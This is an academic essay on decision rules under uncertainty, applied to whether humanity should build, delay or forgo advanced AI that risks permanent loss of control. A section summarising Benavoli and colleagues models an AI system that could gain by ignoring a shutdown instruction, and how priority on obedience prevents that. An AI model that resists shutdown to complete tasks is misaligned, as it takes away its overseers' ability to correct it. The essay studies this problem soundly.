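Lexical priority can still rank the options when maximin cannot, but it switches from forgoing to delay as soon as the chance of loss after forgoing rises above 5 per cent, however large or small the other benefits are. Those benefits matter only if two options carry exactly the same chance of the loss, which will almost never happen. If each further year of delay reduced the chance by a billionth, people would have to keep waiting, no matter how much they gave up by doing so.

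With lexical priority, the whole decision can depend on whether a secret project after a ban is more likely to end human control than an official project after a delay, even if the two probabilities are nearly equal. Fundamental uncertainty makes this worse, because whoever compares the probabilities may have no good grounds for estimating either.

### Where the line would fall

The philosopher Alastair Norcross argues against the view that some values outrank any amount of others. Most people think that one premature death is worse than any number of mild headaches. They may also accept that one death is less bad than some number of mutilations, that those mutilations are less bad than a larger number of slightly less painful injuries, and so on down to sprained ankles and finally headaches. Together, these steps imply that one death is less bad than some number of headaches, which contradicts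 the first belief.

Stefánsson builds a similar chain for risks. He ranks outcomes from worst to best and assumes continuity only between neighbouring ones. He also assumes that if the bad outcome of a gamble becomes one step worse, a higher chance of the good outcome can make up for it. Suppose people would accept a small chance of losing control for one year in return for some benefit. They should then accept a slightly smaller chance of losing it for two years, and a smaller one still for three. If these steps reach the worst outcome, and indifference is transitive, people should accept some chance of the worst outcome too. Unlike earlier versions, this argument does not rely on the independence axiom.

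Kurtulmus compares chains like Norcross's to the paradox of the heap. Removing one grain never seems to stop a heap of sand from being a heap, yet a single grain is not a heap. The words people use to compare outcomes, such as "disabling" or "easy to ignore", also lack sharp boundaries. He concludes that at least one step in the chain is wrong, although nobody can say which. He also thinks the parties in the original position face uncertainty even if they have equal chances of being anyone, because they cannot know exactly where continuity fails. He does not claim they should therefore use maximin.

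In practice, permanence may not supply the sharp boundary that headaches and injuries lack, even though people can recover from losing control for a thousand years and cannot recover from losing it for ever. Anyone who loses control for a year will have some chance of never regaining it, so if no gain can justify any chance of a permanent loss, no gain can justify any chance of a year-long loss either. Control is also a matter of degree. If people lose influence gradually as machines replace them, there may be no particular day on which they stop being able to correct their course. A vague boundary is harmless in most decisions, but it matters under lexical priority, which treats outcomes on either side of the boundary as differently as possible.

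Stefánsson offers a way to keep part of the original intuition. He stops the chain before it reaches catastrophic outcomes and allows some chance of catastrophe only in return for a sufficiently large gain. In his example with ten ranked outcomes, of which only the worst is catastrophic, a person might accept some chance of catastrophe to move from the third-worst outcome to the best, but none for the smaller gain of moving from the fourth-worst to the best. Such a person would refuse to risk humanity's future for an extra minute of life. They might still risk it for a cure for most diseases, so this weaker view does not settle whether to forgo advanced AI. Stefánsson finds it too extreme to say that no gain could be large enough.

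### Lexical priority for an instruction to shut down

A narrower use of lexical priority avoids many of these difficulties. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, apply it to an AI system that has to obey an instruction to shut down. The non-Archimedean utilities in the title are those in which some values outrank any amount of others.

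In one model, a system's only aim is to satisfy a person's preferences, which it learns from her choices. It can carry out a proposal immediately, do nothing, or defer to her, in which case she either approves the proposal or switches the system off. If she always recognises the better option, deferring is never worse than the alternatives. If she sometimes makes mistakes and the system is certain of her preferences, deferring is never optimal. Suppose the system is certain that its proposal is worth 10 to her and the status quo 8, and that she would wrongly reject the proposal one time in five. Deferring is then worth 9.6, compared with 10 for acting immediately.

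Uncertainty can change this. If the proposal is equally likely to be worth 20 or −10, the status quo is worth 0, and she judges correctly nine times in ten, the expected value is 5 for acting immediately and 8.5 for deferring to her. Benavoli and colleagues prove that uncertainty is necessary for a system to defer to a fallible person, but not that it is sufficient. In 1,000 simulations, a system that used only one best estimate of the person's preferences never deferred.

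A person may have several aims that she cannot always weigh against one another. If a designer forces her to choose between options she cannot compare, she may choose differently each time and appear to be making mistakes. If she is allowed to say that she cannot rank them, the result for a rational person holds again, and no other action is better than deferring to her.

For the shutdown problem, Benavoli and colleagues require that the system never block a shutdown when told to shut down, and never cause one when told to keep running. They also assume that the value of its tasks and the value of shutting down do not depend on each other. The system's utility is then the sum of the two values, and the system can meet both requirements only if the value of shutting down depends on what the person has told it to do.

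One way to achieve this is a fixed bonus for obedience. If the best and worst results of a task differ by at most 10, a bonus of 15 is enough for one task. But a system that could complete two more tasks by ignoring the instruction might gain 20, so the bonus has to grow with the number of tasks. An infinite bonus fails because every obedient action would be infinitely good, and the system could not tell useful work from useless work. The solution is to give each action separate scores for obedience and the task, and to compare task scores only when obedience scores are equal. Benavoli and colleagues prove that this produces the same choices as a large enough bonus, and it works for any number of tasks.

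Benavoli and colleagues conclude that safe AI requires non-Archimedean utilities. Their proof supports this only if the number of tasks has no known limit, since otherwise a finite bonus is enough. It also assumes that the system can be sure of complying, so it never has to weigh a tiny chance of disobedience against a large benefit. They acknowledge that other commands are harder. Driving a car always carries some chance of killing someone, so a system that gave absolute priority to "do not kill" might refuse to drive at all. An instruction to shut down is clearer, but it still requires a safe way to shut down, such as handing over from an autopilot to a qualified pilot. They leave open how to build a system with such priorities.

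People deciding whether to develop advanced AI are in much the same position as the driver. They can give a shutdown instruction absolute priority in a system's design, but they cannot be certain that the design will work, so they still have to decide how much chance of failure to accept.

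## Decision rules between maximin and expected utility

Someone who rejects absolute priority for any single value may still find expected utility too risky for a choice that could end human control. Several rules lie between maximin and expected utility. Some, like maximin, use no probabilities, but they also consider outcomes other than the worst. Others use probabilities but give extra weight to bad outcomes or to pessimistic estimates.

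### Rules without probabilities

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed in 1951 that a chooser without probabilities should consider both the worst and the best outcome of each option. If α is the weight on the worst, the value of an option is

α × (worst outcome) + (1 − α) × (best outcome).

When α is 1, the rule is maximin. A smaller α suits someone who sees no more reason to expect the worst outcome than the best. In the technology example, building now is worth 100(1 − α), delaying is worth 90(1 − α) and forgoing is worth 40. The rule therefore selects building now if α is below 0.6 and forgoing if it is above 0.6.

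Hurwicz's rule never selects delay, because it ignores every outcome between the best and the worst. Delay succeeds in two states and building now in only one, but a single success determines an option's best outcome. Even if delay succeeded in 99 states out of a hundred and building now in only one, the rule would rank building now higher for any α below 1.

The chooser also has to set the weight α without evidence. If losing control has a utility of −1,000 instead of 0, building now is better than forgoing only if α is below about 5.5 per cent. An expected utility maximiser would do the same calculation with the probability of losing control in place of α. But α expresses the chooser's pessimism, and nobody can find out by research whether it should be 5 or 6 per cent.

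Minimax regret, which Leonard Savage suggested in the same year, compares each outcome with the best that people could have achieved in that state. The regret of option c in state s is

(highest utility available in s) − w(c, s),

and the rule selects the option whose largest regret is smallest.

| Option | Regret in state 1 | Regret in state 2 | Regret in state 3 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
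| Build now | 0 | 90 | 40 | 90 |
| Delay | 10 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Forgo | 60 | 50 | 0 | 60 |

Delay wins because it is never very far from the best option. It falls 40 short of forgoing in state 3, whereas forgoing falls 60 short of building now in state 1. The rule appeals to people who think missed benefits need justifying as well as losses. Its choice also depends on how bad losing control is, as it does under Hurwicz's rule. If losing control has a utility of −L, delay's regret in state 3 is 40 + L, and the rule switches to forgoing once L is above 20, however improbable state 3 is.

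The best-known objection to minimax regret is that adding an option nobody chooses can change the result. Suppose a crash programme to develop a different technology becomes available, and the programme is worth 75 in state 3 and 10 in the other two states. Delay's regret in state 3 rises to 75, while forgoing still has a largest regret of 60. Building now and the crash programme each have a largest regret of 90. Minimax regret now selects forgoing instead of delay, although neither option has changed.

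Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, defends violations of this kind. He thinks a rational response to unknown probabilities aims at robustness, and that which choice is robust depends on the alternatives. That is plausible if a robust choice is one that never does much worse than the best available option would have done. In a political debate, however, this dependence gives a lot of influence to whoever draws up the list of options, since a campaigner could help a ban win by adding a proposal that no one supports.

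### The worst of several probabilities

People who cannot give exact probabilities may still be able to give a range. For such cases the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed maxmin expected utility in 1989. The chooser starts with a set P of all the probability distributions that seem admissible, works out an option's expected utility under each, and keeps the lowest:

V(c) = the minimum, over all p in P, of p₁w(c, 1) + p₂w(c, 2) + p₃w(c, 3).

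The rule is equivalent to expected utility if P contains one distribution and to maximin if P contains every possible distribution. The value of delay is 90 × (1 − p), where p is the highest probability that any distribution in P assigns to state 3, so delay beats forgoing when p is below 5/9. Someone who can say only that the probability of state 3 is between 1 and 30 per cent would value delay at 63 and prefer it to forgoing.

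The rule explains a pattern of choice that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. One urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour they must bet on. No single probability explains this, because if red has less than an even chance in the second urn, black has more. But if the admissible probabilities of red range from 0.3 to 0.7, a bet that pays 100 for a correct colour has a lowest expected value of 30 in the second urn, against 50 in the first.

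The difficulty is deciding which distributions belong in the set. If one expert puts the probability of state 3 at 70 per cent and all the others put it below 30, including that expert's estimate lowers the value of delay from at least 63 to 27, below the value of forgoing, and leaves the other experts with no influence.

In *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, Buchak (2023) describes a less extreme version called α-maximin, which takes a weighted average of the lowest and highest expected utilities. If the admitted probabilities of state 3 run from 1 to 70 per cent, delay's expected utility runs from 27 to 89.1. With three quarters of the weight on the lower figure, delay scores about 42.5, slightly more than forgoing. Unlike Hurwicz's rule, α-maximin takes account of middle outcomes, because both figures are averages over all the states. But the chooser has to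 justify the weight as well as the set of probabilities.

### Giving worse outcomes more weight

The philosopher Lara Buchak is best known for a rule that keeps exact probabilities but lets people give extra weight to worse outcomes. In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2017), she explains it with the example of someone who could leave a dull, secure job, which has a utility of 4, to join a start-up. The start-up has a 20 per cent chance of a utility of 1, a 50 per cent chance of 4, a 29 per cent chance of 6 and a 1 per cent chance of 7. Its expected utility is 4.01, so an expected utility maximiser would join.

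One can reach the same 4.01 in steps. The person will get at least 1 for certain, has an 80 per cent chance of at least 3 more, a 30 per cent chance of at least 2 more on top of that, and a 1 per cent chance of a final 1. Risk-weighted expected utility replaces each of these probabilities p with r(p), where r is the person's risk function. If u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on are the utilities from worst to best, the value of a gamble is

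u₁ + r(chance of at least u₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(chance of at least u₃) × (u₃ − u₂) + …

If r(p) is p², the start-up has a value of 1 + 0.64 × 3 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.0001 × 1, or about 3.1, and the person should keep the secure job. The rule is expected utility if r(p) is p, and maximin if r(p) is 0 for every p below 1. Someone bold might use the square root of p, which gives the start-up a value of 4.88.

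Under the function p², a gamble's value is the average result of running it twice, independently, and keeping the worse outcome. In the technology example with equally likely states, delay must succeed in both runs to yield 90, and the chance of that is 4/9. Delay therefore has a value of 40, the same as forgoing, while building now has a value of only 11.1. With the original probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, the values are 81.2 for delay, 64 for building now and 40 for forgoing.

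Two runs are about twice as likely as one to include an improbable disaster, so weighting by p² roughly halves the chance of disaster that someone will accept. If losing control has a utility of −1,000, the highest acceptable chance of it after a delay falls from 4.6 to 2.3 per cent. This rule is more cautious than expected utility but far less cautious than maximin.

Buchak defends the rule by arguing that how someone should value a gamble depends on how much they value each outcome, how likely each outcome is, and how much they would give up in good scenarios to improve bad ones. She thinks prudence and venturesomeness are both reasonable aims, and that no argument shows that one balance between them is correct.

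The rule also permits a combination of choices that the economist Maurice Allais identified. Ahmed's *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, a review of her book on the theory, notes that most people have two preferences. They prefer a certain million dollars to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of five million, an 89 per cent chance of one million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. They also prefer a 10 per cent chance of five million to an 11 per cent chance of one million. An expected utility maximiser cannot have both preferences. If nothing has a utility of 0, one million a utility of 1 and five million a utility of u, the first preference requires 0.11 to be greater than 0.10u, and the second requires it to be smaller. Under the rule, with p² and a u of 2, the certain million has a higher value than the gamble (1 against 0.9901), and the chance of five million has a higher value than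 the chance of one million (0.02 against 0.0121).

A chooser can easily count the same caution twice with this rule. The figures of 11.1, 40 and 40 assume that the utilities in the example measure how good the outcomes are, apart from anyone's attitude to risk. But those utilities came from the chooser's preferences among gambles. For someone who uses p², the same preferences imply a utility of only 16 for forgoing and 81 for a successful delay. With equally likely states, building now then scores 11.1, delay 36 and forgoing 16, the same ranking as under expected utility. People whose utilities already express their caution have no reason to add it again through r.

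### Unknown probabilities and known risks

Buchak distinguishes ambiguity aversion, which is caution because the probabilities are unknown, from risk avoidance, which is caution even when they are known. Someone is averse to ambiguity if they would delay the technology knowing that state 3 had a probability of 30 per cent, but would forgo it knowing only that the probability was between 1 and 60 per cent. Someone who would forgo it at a known 40 per cent is avoiding risk, at least on the original utilities, since delay then has an expected utility of 54. A person can have either attitude without the other. Someone with both can calculate an option's risk-weighted value under each admitted distribution and keep the lowest. With p², they prefer delay only if the highest admitted probability of state 3 is below 1/3, instead of 5/9.

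Buchak asks in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) which attitude better supports Rawls's difference principle and the precautionary principle. In its strong form, the precautionary principle requires serious measures against any serious harm that people cannot rule out. She prefers risk avoidance because she thinks it picks out the ethical facts that matter to defenders of these principles. This seems right about the difference principle, because its defenders care how badly off the worst-off are and would care just as much if everyone knew the exact size of each social class.

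The two attitudes call for different AI research. If people hesitate only because estimates of state 3's probability vary widely, better evidence could remove their reason for caution. If they are avoiding risk, they will remain cautious even with perfect estimates, and only making the technology safer will help.

Risk avoidance also explains why it might matter that a choice is made only once. In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (2019), Buchak compares a coin toss for ten dollars or nothing with a certain four dollars. Someone who weights a probability p of the better outcome as p², and values money in proportion to its amount, would take the four dollars, because a single toss is worth $2.50 to them. Offered a hundred tosses or a certain $400, the same person would take the tosses, which are worth about $472 to them, because wins and losses largely even out. People can't even out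 a risk of permanently losing control by taking it repeatedly. Under expected utility, each toss is worth the same however many there are, so finality has a role in Buchak's theory that it lacks in Harsanyi's.

### Buchak's argument from the veil

Buchak uses her rule to find a position between those of Rawls and Harsanyi. Like Harsanyi, she gives the chooser an equal chance of being each person, as a way of treating people equally, and assumes that the chooser can compare different people's utilities, though she defends neither in detail. She disagrees with him about how the chooser should evaluate the resulting gamble.

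Since Buchak thinks many attitudes to risk are reasonable, she has to say which one the people behind the veil should have. She bases her answer on decisions that people make for one another. Suppose an acquaintance has hurt his shoulder and is equally likely to have a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm but cause intense pain in a pulled muscle. Ice would do nothing for a spasm and give mild relief to a pulled muscle. A person might reasonably choose heat for their own shoulder, but Buchak thinks they should choose ice for someone whose attitude to risk they do not know. If a pulled muscle were extremely unlikely, heat would be acceptable.

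She concludes that when people choose for someone else, they should assume the most cautious reasonable attitude to risk unless they know that the person's attitude is different. Even if most people would accept a risk, one should not impose it on a stranger if a sizeable minority would refuse it. Majority opinion can be a sensible guide to tastes, however, as when someone buys a stranger the more popular flavour of ice cream.

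If everyone behind the veil has this cautious attitude, they will all choose arrangements by giving more weight to people who are worse off relative to others, but some weight to everybody. Buchak calls this view relative prioritarianism. The weights depend on the risk function. In the earlier example of ten people, the unequal arrangement has a value of 82.9 with p², which is still better than 60 for everyone. With p⁶, its value is about 57.8, which is worse. Buchak does not say how cautious a reasonable person's risk function can be, so her argument supports some priority for the worse off but does not settle how much.

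Buchak also offers a justification based on complaints. Anyone who would have done better under another arrangement can ask why people did not choose it, and those who are worse off deserve a stronger answer. Better-off people can fairly easily accept losing 20 units so that others gain 10, but she doubts that they could easily accept losing 2,000 for the same gain. Maximin would require that sacrifice if the 10 units went to the worst-off.

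Her theory allows people to take more risks with their own lives than they impose on others. She cites a health care study by Eric Nord in which participants gave the interests of the worst-off about five times as much weight as those of the best-off, although most were much less cautious about risks to themselves. We would expect this difference if the weights for society come from the most cautious reasonable attitude, since most people are less cautious than that.

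Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, follows Rawls in rejecting the argument's assumption of equal chances. Nebel (2020), in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, grants that assumption but argues that when there is also uncertainty about the world, Buchak's method can recommend choices that everyone affected would rationally reject.

| Policy | Ann, if heads | Ann, if tails | Bob, if heads | Bob, if tails |
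|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 30 | 30 | 100 | 100 |
| Risky | 0 | 100 | 99 | 99 |

If Ann uses p², the risky policy is worth 25 to her, so she prefers the safe one. Bob also prefers the safe policy, because he would lose 1 unit under the risky one. But someone choosing behind the veil faces four equally likely positions, and the same function gives the risky policy 55.75 and the safe one 47.5. That person therefore imposes the risky policy on Ann and Bob, although neither wants it.

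Nebel also shows that the method can select a policy certain to produce a distribution that is worse by the same standard. Suppose the risky policy gives one person 0 and the other 100 if a coin lands heads, and gives both 99 if it lands tails. The safe policy gives both people 30 after heads and 100 after tails. The safe distribution scores higher in both cases, 30 to 25 after heads and 100 to 99 after tails, yet the chooser again prefers the risky policy.

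Buchak limits her argument to arrangements whose effects are certain, so these cases do not contradict her claim, but they make it hard to extend the argument to AI, where nobody knows which state is actual. One could weight people within each state and then use another rule across states. But a person behind the veil faces both kinds of uncertainty at once, so that person's choice would no longer justify the result.

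### Plans that people later abandon

A more general objection is that people who depart from expected utility may make a plan and then refuse to carry it out, even though nothing unexpected has happened. Suppose the three states have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. People delay the technology, and during the delay they will learn whether state 1 holds. If it does, they will build and receive a utility of 90. If it doesn't, they can stop, for a utility of 40, or carry on, with a 60 per cent chance of receiving 90 and a 40 per cent chance of losing control.

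Before they learn anything, people who use p² prefer to carry on whatever they find out. That plan has an 80 per cent chance of success and a value of 57.6, compared with 52.5 for a plan to stop after bad news. But once they have received bad news, carrying on is worth only 32.4 to them and stopping is worth 40, so they stop. An expected utility maximiser would prefer to carry on both before the news, by 72 to 65, and after bad news, by 54 to 40.

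People who foresee that they will change their minds have a reason to avoid learning whether the technology is safe. If they don't learn, they will carry on, which they now value at 57.6. If they do, they will follow the plan that they value at 52.5. They would therefore give up as much as 5 units to suppress free evidence on the question.

Maxmin expected utility can also lead someone to pay to avoid information. Suppose a ticket pays 100 if a fair coin lands heads, so it is worth 50. Before seeing the coin, the holder can learn whether it "matches" an unrelated event whose probability is completely unknown. Heads matches if the event happens, and tails matches if it doesn't. If the holder learns that they match, the chance of heads becomes the unknown chance of the event. If they don't match, it becomes one minus that chance. In either case the chance of heads could be anywhere from 0 to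 1, so the ticket's lowest expected value falls from 50 to 0. The holder would therefore pay not to hear the answer.

Defenders of these rules reply that people can be resolute, choosing the best plan at the start and sticking to it. People can also predict their later choices and pick the best plan that they will actually follow, though this sometimes leaves them worse off. Buchak says that people should evaluate whole paths of choices rather than each choice in isolation. For rules that use sets of probabilities, the economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider showed in 2003 that the conflict disappears if the set has a certain structure, though this requirement excludes some sets that a reasonable person might hold.

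Some defenders add that inconsistency does harm only if somebody exploits it with a series of bets, which few real decisions allow. This does not address the refusal of free evidence, which can happen without an exploiter. Resoluteness is the better reply, but it is harder for a country than for a person. A government that plans a long delay may be out of office when the test results arrive, and its successor has little reason to follow a plan that now looks too risky. Anyone who wants to use these rules for AI needs to explain how people would commit to looking at safety evidence they would rather not see.

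### A floor under the average

Another compromise resembles the mixed principle that Rawls compared with his own, which combined a high average with a guaranteed minimum. If the floor is F, the rule is to

maximise the average utility, provided that the lowest utility is at least F.

In the earlier example of two equally large groups, the difference principle selected 60 and 80. With a floor of 50, the rule selects 55 and 120 instead, because nobody falls below the floor and the average is higher. This is attractive because losing a decent minimum seems to matter in a different way from missing a gain above it.

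When the uncertainty is about the state of the world, the corresponding rule is to maximise expected utility among options whose worst outcome is at least F. In the technology example, any floor above 0 and no higher than 40 rules out every option except forgoing the technology, which maximin also selects. A less strict version limits the chance of disaster instead. If people allow at most a 5 per cent chance of losing control, delay is permissible and has the highest expected utility. If they allow at most 1 per cent, they must forgo the technology.

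The main weakness of a floor is that decisions depend so much on exactly where it is set. With a floor of 50, keeping one person from falling to 49 takes precedence over any gain to everyone else, as it would under lexical priority, while a fall from 60 to 51 receives no special weight. In the example, the choice between delaying the technology and forgoing it depends on whether the limit is 4 or 5 per cent, and it would be difficult to defend either limit over the other.

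### What people choose behind an experimental veil

Floor rules have support from experiments in which many people chose them. In *Choosing Justice*, Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992) argue that no one person can know enough about other people's values to work out what impartial people would agree on, as Rawls and Harsanyi each tried to do alone. They therefore put groups of people in a laboratory under conditions that approximate the veil of ignorance.

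Each group of five discussed four principles for distributing income: maximise the lowest income, maximise the average, maximise the average with a guaranteed floor, or maximise the average while limiting the gap between the highest and lowest incomes. The members had to agree on a principle before being randomly assigned to the income classes that determined their pay. The groups overwhelmingly preferred the average with a floor. Very few chose the principle Rawls had predicted, maximising the lowest income, and the one Harsanyi had predicted, maximising the average alone, was also unpopular.

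Researchers in Poland repeated the first of these experiments. In a later experiment with 470 participants at two sites, people ranked the floor 1.59 on average, on a scale from 1 (best) to 4, and only 11 per cent gave first place to maximising the lowest income. Wolf and Lenger (2013), in *Choosing Inequality*, likewise found that participants generally accepted stark inequality if there was a strong income floor.

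Other experiments give more support to Harsanyi. Participants in Bruner's *Decisions behind the veil* widely supported both utilitarianism and fair equality of opportunity, but gave utilitarianism priority. *Veil of Ignorance Increases Utilitarian Moral Judgment* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2017) reports three experiments in which reasoning behind a veil made people more willing to accept the utilitarian answer. The cases included a medical decision, an autonomous vehicle and the footbridge dilemma, in which someone can save several people by pushing one person to his death.

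The wording of the question may also matter. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) asked people, without a veil of ignorance, which of three health proposals was the best compromise between three equally large groups. One proposal might give the groups benefits of 1, 101 and 101, and another 51 each. The first has the larger sum, 203 against 153, but the second has the larger product. When the sum and the product favoured different proposals, participants strongly preferred the one with the larger product. Using the product favours more equal benefits but, unlike maximin, doesn't consider only the group that gains least.

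In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) applied the veil to an AI assistant in five online studies with 2,508 participants. Each participant harvested trees in one of four fields, some much denser than others, and earned a bonus that grew with the harvest. The other three harvesters were bots, though in most of the studies participants believed the bots were people. Each participant chose the principle an AI assistant would follow when helping with the harvest. It could help the most disadvantaged players or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping players who already had dense fields. Only some participants knew their field before choosing.

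| Study | Participants | What was different | Odds of choosing to help the disadvantaged, behind the veil compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic version | 9.3 times as high |
| 2 | 890 | Larger, preregistered repeat | 2.6 times as high |
| 3 | 891 | Real-time game | 2.2 times as high |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the others were bots | 4.5 times as high |
| 5 | 235 | Labels "Principle A" and "Principle B" | No significant difference |

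When Weidinger and colleagues repeated the first study with more people, the very large effect shrank but did not disappear. After the harvest, they gave participants a new field and asked them to choose again. In the second study, some participants had chosen to help the disadvantaged but would now earn more by switching. Among these participants, 66 per cent of the veil group kept their original choice, compared with 30 per cent of the control group.

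Most participants behind the veil chose to help the worst-off, which seems to conflict with what Frohlich and Oppenheimer found. But Weidinger and colleagues offered only two principles, neither of which combined a guaranteed minimum with as large a harvest as possible above it. They suggest testing principles of that kind. The two experiments are compatible if most people want to protect the worst-off without giving them absolute priority.

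These results are weak evidence of how people would choose if they could permanently lose control. The largest harvest bonus was £1.50, and even the worst field produced some trees. In both experiments, participants were uncertain about their own position, not about whether a technology would end in disaster, and they could expect their ordinary lives to continue whatever they chose. A society can also provide an income floor by taxing people who are better off, but nobody outside humanity could compensate it if everyone lost control.

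Weidinger and colleagues also tested why people chose as they did, and their findings make the results even harder to apply to a shared disaster. In the first study, attitudes to risk explained only 6.5 per cent of the variation in choices behind the veil, while mentions of fairness explained 51.2 per cent. The second figure may be somewhat inflated, because participants mentioned fairness when explaining a choice they had already made, and "fair" is a natural word for helping the disadvantaged. But if fairness was the main reason, the choices reflect how participants think people should share benefits rather than how much risk they would accept. When everyone would lose control together, there is no better-off group to take from, so a preference for fairness gives little guidance on whether to run the risk.

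## Whose interests and risk attitudes count when the choice settles who will exist

In the examples so far, the same people exist whichever option is chosen. The ill woman and the young man, for instance, are alive whether people build the technology now or wait. But a choice that could lead to human extinction also settles who will ever live. Many people think extinction would be terrible for reasons beyond the deaths it involves. Mogensen (2023) points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, and that the key difference seems to be that others will outlive them. Some models of the AI decision leave those others out by counting only people now alive. Neither Harsanyi's version of the veil of ignorance nor Rawls's was designed to include them, though the veil looks like a good way to do so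 because someone behind it might belong to any century.

### How many people the observer might be

Harsanyi's observer has a 1/n chance of being each of n people, so n must be the same under every option. Suppose 10 billion people are alive now, each with a lifetime utility of 80. Either they have no children and humanity dies out peacefully, or 90 billion more people live after them. On this scale, unlike the one in the technology example, 0 means a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it.

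| History | Utility of each later person | Total, in billions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peaceful extinction | No later people | 800 | 80 |
| Survival with human control | 60 | 6,200 | 62 |
| Survival without control, in comfort | 20 | 2,600 | 26 |
| Survival without control, in misery | −20 | −1,000 | −10 |

If the observer has an equal chance of being anyone who actually lives, extinction is the best of these histories, with an average of 80 against 62 for survival with control. The later people have good lives, but each of them lowers the average. By total utility, survival with control is far better than extinction. Harsanyi's derivation assumes a fixed number of people, in which case the two measures always rank options the same way, so it gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

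Both measures have implications that most people find hard to accept. If everyone's life so far had a utility of −50, adding people with lives at −40 would raise the average and so count as an improvement by that measure. By total utility, 7,000 billion people whose lives are barely worth living, at 1, would be better than the 100 billion who keep control in the table. Parfit called this kind of result the repugnant conclusion.

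The observer could instead have an equal chance of being each of the 100 billion people who might live. That fixes n, but the observer then needs a value, v, for never existing. Survival with control still scores 62, while extinction scores 8 + 0.9v. If v is 0, the ranking matches the one by total utility. If v is above 60, extinction is better. In general, an extra person improves a history only if their life has utility above v. Antinatalists take an extreme position on this. According to Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, they consider extinction obligatory even if the additional people would have been happy and made nobody else worse off.

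Harsanyi's method cannot supply v. His observer takes on each person's own preferences, and someone who never exists has none.

Uncertainty about the number of people causes a further problem, because two ways of averaging can rank policies differently. Suppose one policy has an even chance of leaving one person with 100 or nine people with 20 each, and another is certain to leave five people with 40 each. If the observer averages across people within each state and then over states, the first policy scores 60 and the second 40. If the observer divides the expected total by the expected number of people, the first scores 28 and the second 40. The two methods always agree when the same people exist in every state.

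Even if we judge outcomes by total utility, extinction is not bad in every case. Michael Da Silva argues that large enough gains to the present generation could make up for the loss of future lives. But in the example, each of the 10 billion people would have to gain 540 units, nearly seven times the value of their whole life.

### What Rawls's parties owe to later generations

Rawls avoids having to value non-existence. The parties in his original position know that they exist and all belong to one generation, though not which one. He thought imagining a meeting of everyone who could ever live would stretch the idea too far. He also thought the parties would prefer average to total utility, since none of them gains from a larger total.

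But if the parties all belong to one generation, they could agree to save nothing for the next, since they can't change whether earlier generations saved. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls therefore assumes that the parties care about their nearer descendants. He later preferred to require that they choose a principle they would want all earlier generations to have followed. Under his resulting just savings principle, each generation passes on enough capital, knowledge and culture for the next to establish just institutions and then maintain them. Once those institutions are secure, no further net saving is necessary. The difference principle can't govern saving between generations, because later generations can't help the earliest and poorest.

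The principle covers what one generation leaves to the next, but not whether there should be a next one or how large it should be. Even Rawls's later requirement does not fill this gap. If an earlier generation had chosen to have no children, the parties would not exist, but they already know that they do, so they have nothing to fear from a principle that permits it. Caring about descendants does not help much either, since a generation that has no children has no descendants to let down. (A violent extinction is different, because it would violate the rights of people already alive.)

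Rawls's savings principle applies to a permanent loss of control because future people would live with the consequences. A generation that gave up control for good would leave its successors under institutions they could never reform. Rawls would have grounds to condemn this even if the successors were comfortable. His theory may therefore give stronger grounds for objecting to comfortable powerlessness than to peaceful extinction, although total utility is higher under powerlessness (2,600, compared with 800 under extinction).

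It may still be hard to say who could complain. Building advanced AI would change how people live, whom they meet and when they have children, so most people who later lived under the machines would never have existed if their ancestors had not built them. This is Parfit's non-identity problem. Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, thinks that if such people have lives worth living, the reasons for choosing otherwise must be impersonal, because nobody was owed a different choice. Kumar (2018), in *Risking Future Generations*, argues that a policy which puts future people at risk of badly compromised lives can wrong the people who live them. Rawls's principle avoids part of this dispute because it concerns what a generation receives, whoever its members turn out to be.

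### Pettigrew's argument

In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2022) shows how risk aversion can count against preventing extinction. His target is longtermism, the view that the most urgent priorities are to ensure that humanity has a long future and to make that future good. Longtermists usually defend this view by calculating expected value.

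Pettigrew assumes total hedonism, the view that an outcome's value is the pleasure in it minus the pain. He then replaces expected utility with Buchak's risk-weighted rule, which gives extra weight to worse outcomes. His unit of value is one year of human life at an extraordinary level of pleasure. The best future has 10 billion people living at that level for a billion years, and the worst has as many people suffering for as long, perhaps enslaved by a small oligarchy. The last column gives each future's weight under the risk function p¹·⁵.

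| Future | Value | Probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Middling | 10¹¹ | About 99% | About 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | About 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

A donor can give to the Happy Future Fund, which lowers the probability of extinction by one in 100,000, or to the Quiet End Foundation, which raises it by the same amount. The probabilities of the other outcomes change in proportion. Lowering the risk of extinction therefore makes both extreme futures slightly more likely, but adds a hundred times as much probability to the happy one. A donation to the Happy Future Fund raises expected utility by about a billion units.

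With p¹·⁵, the donor gains about 4.8 million units from the greater chance of the happy future and 1.5 million from the middling one, but loses about 15.2 million from the greater chance of the miserable one. The donation to the Happy Future Fund does about 9 million units of harm, and a donation to the Quiet End Foundation does about as much good. This is a moderate degree of caution, equivalent to preferring a certain 36 units to an even chance of 100 or nothing.

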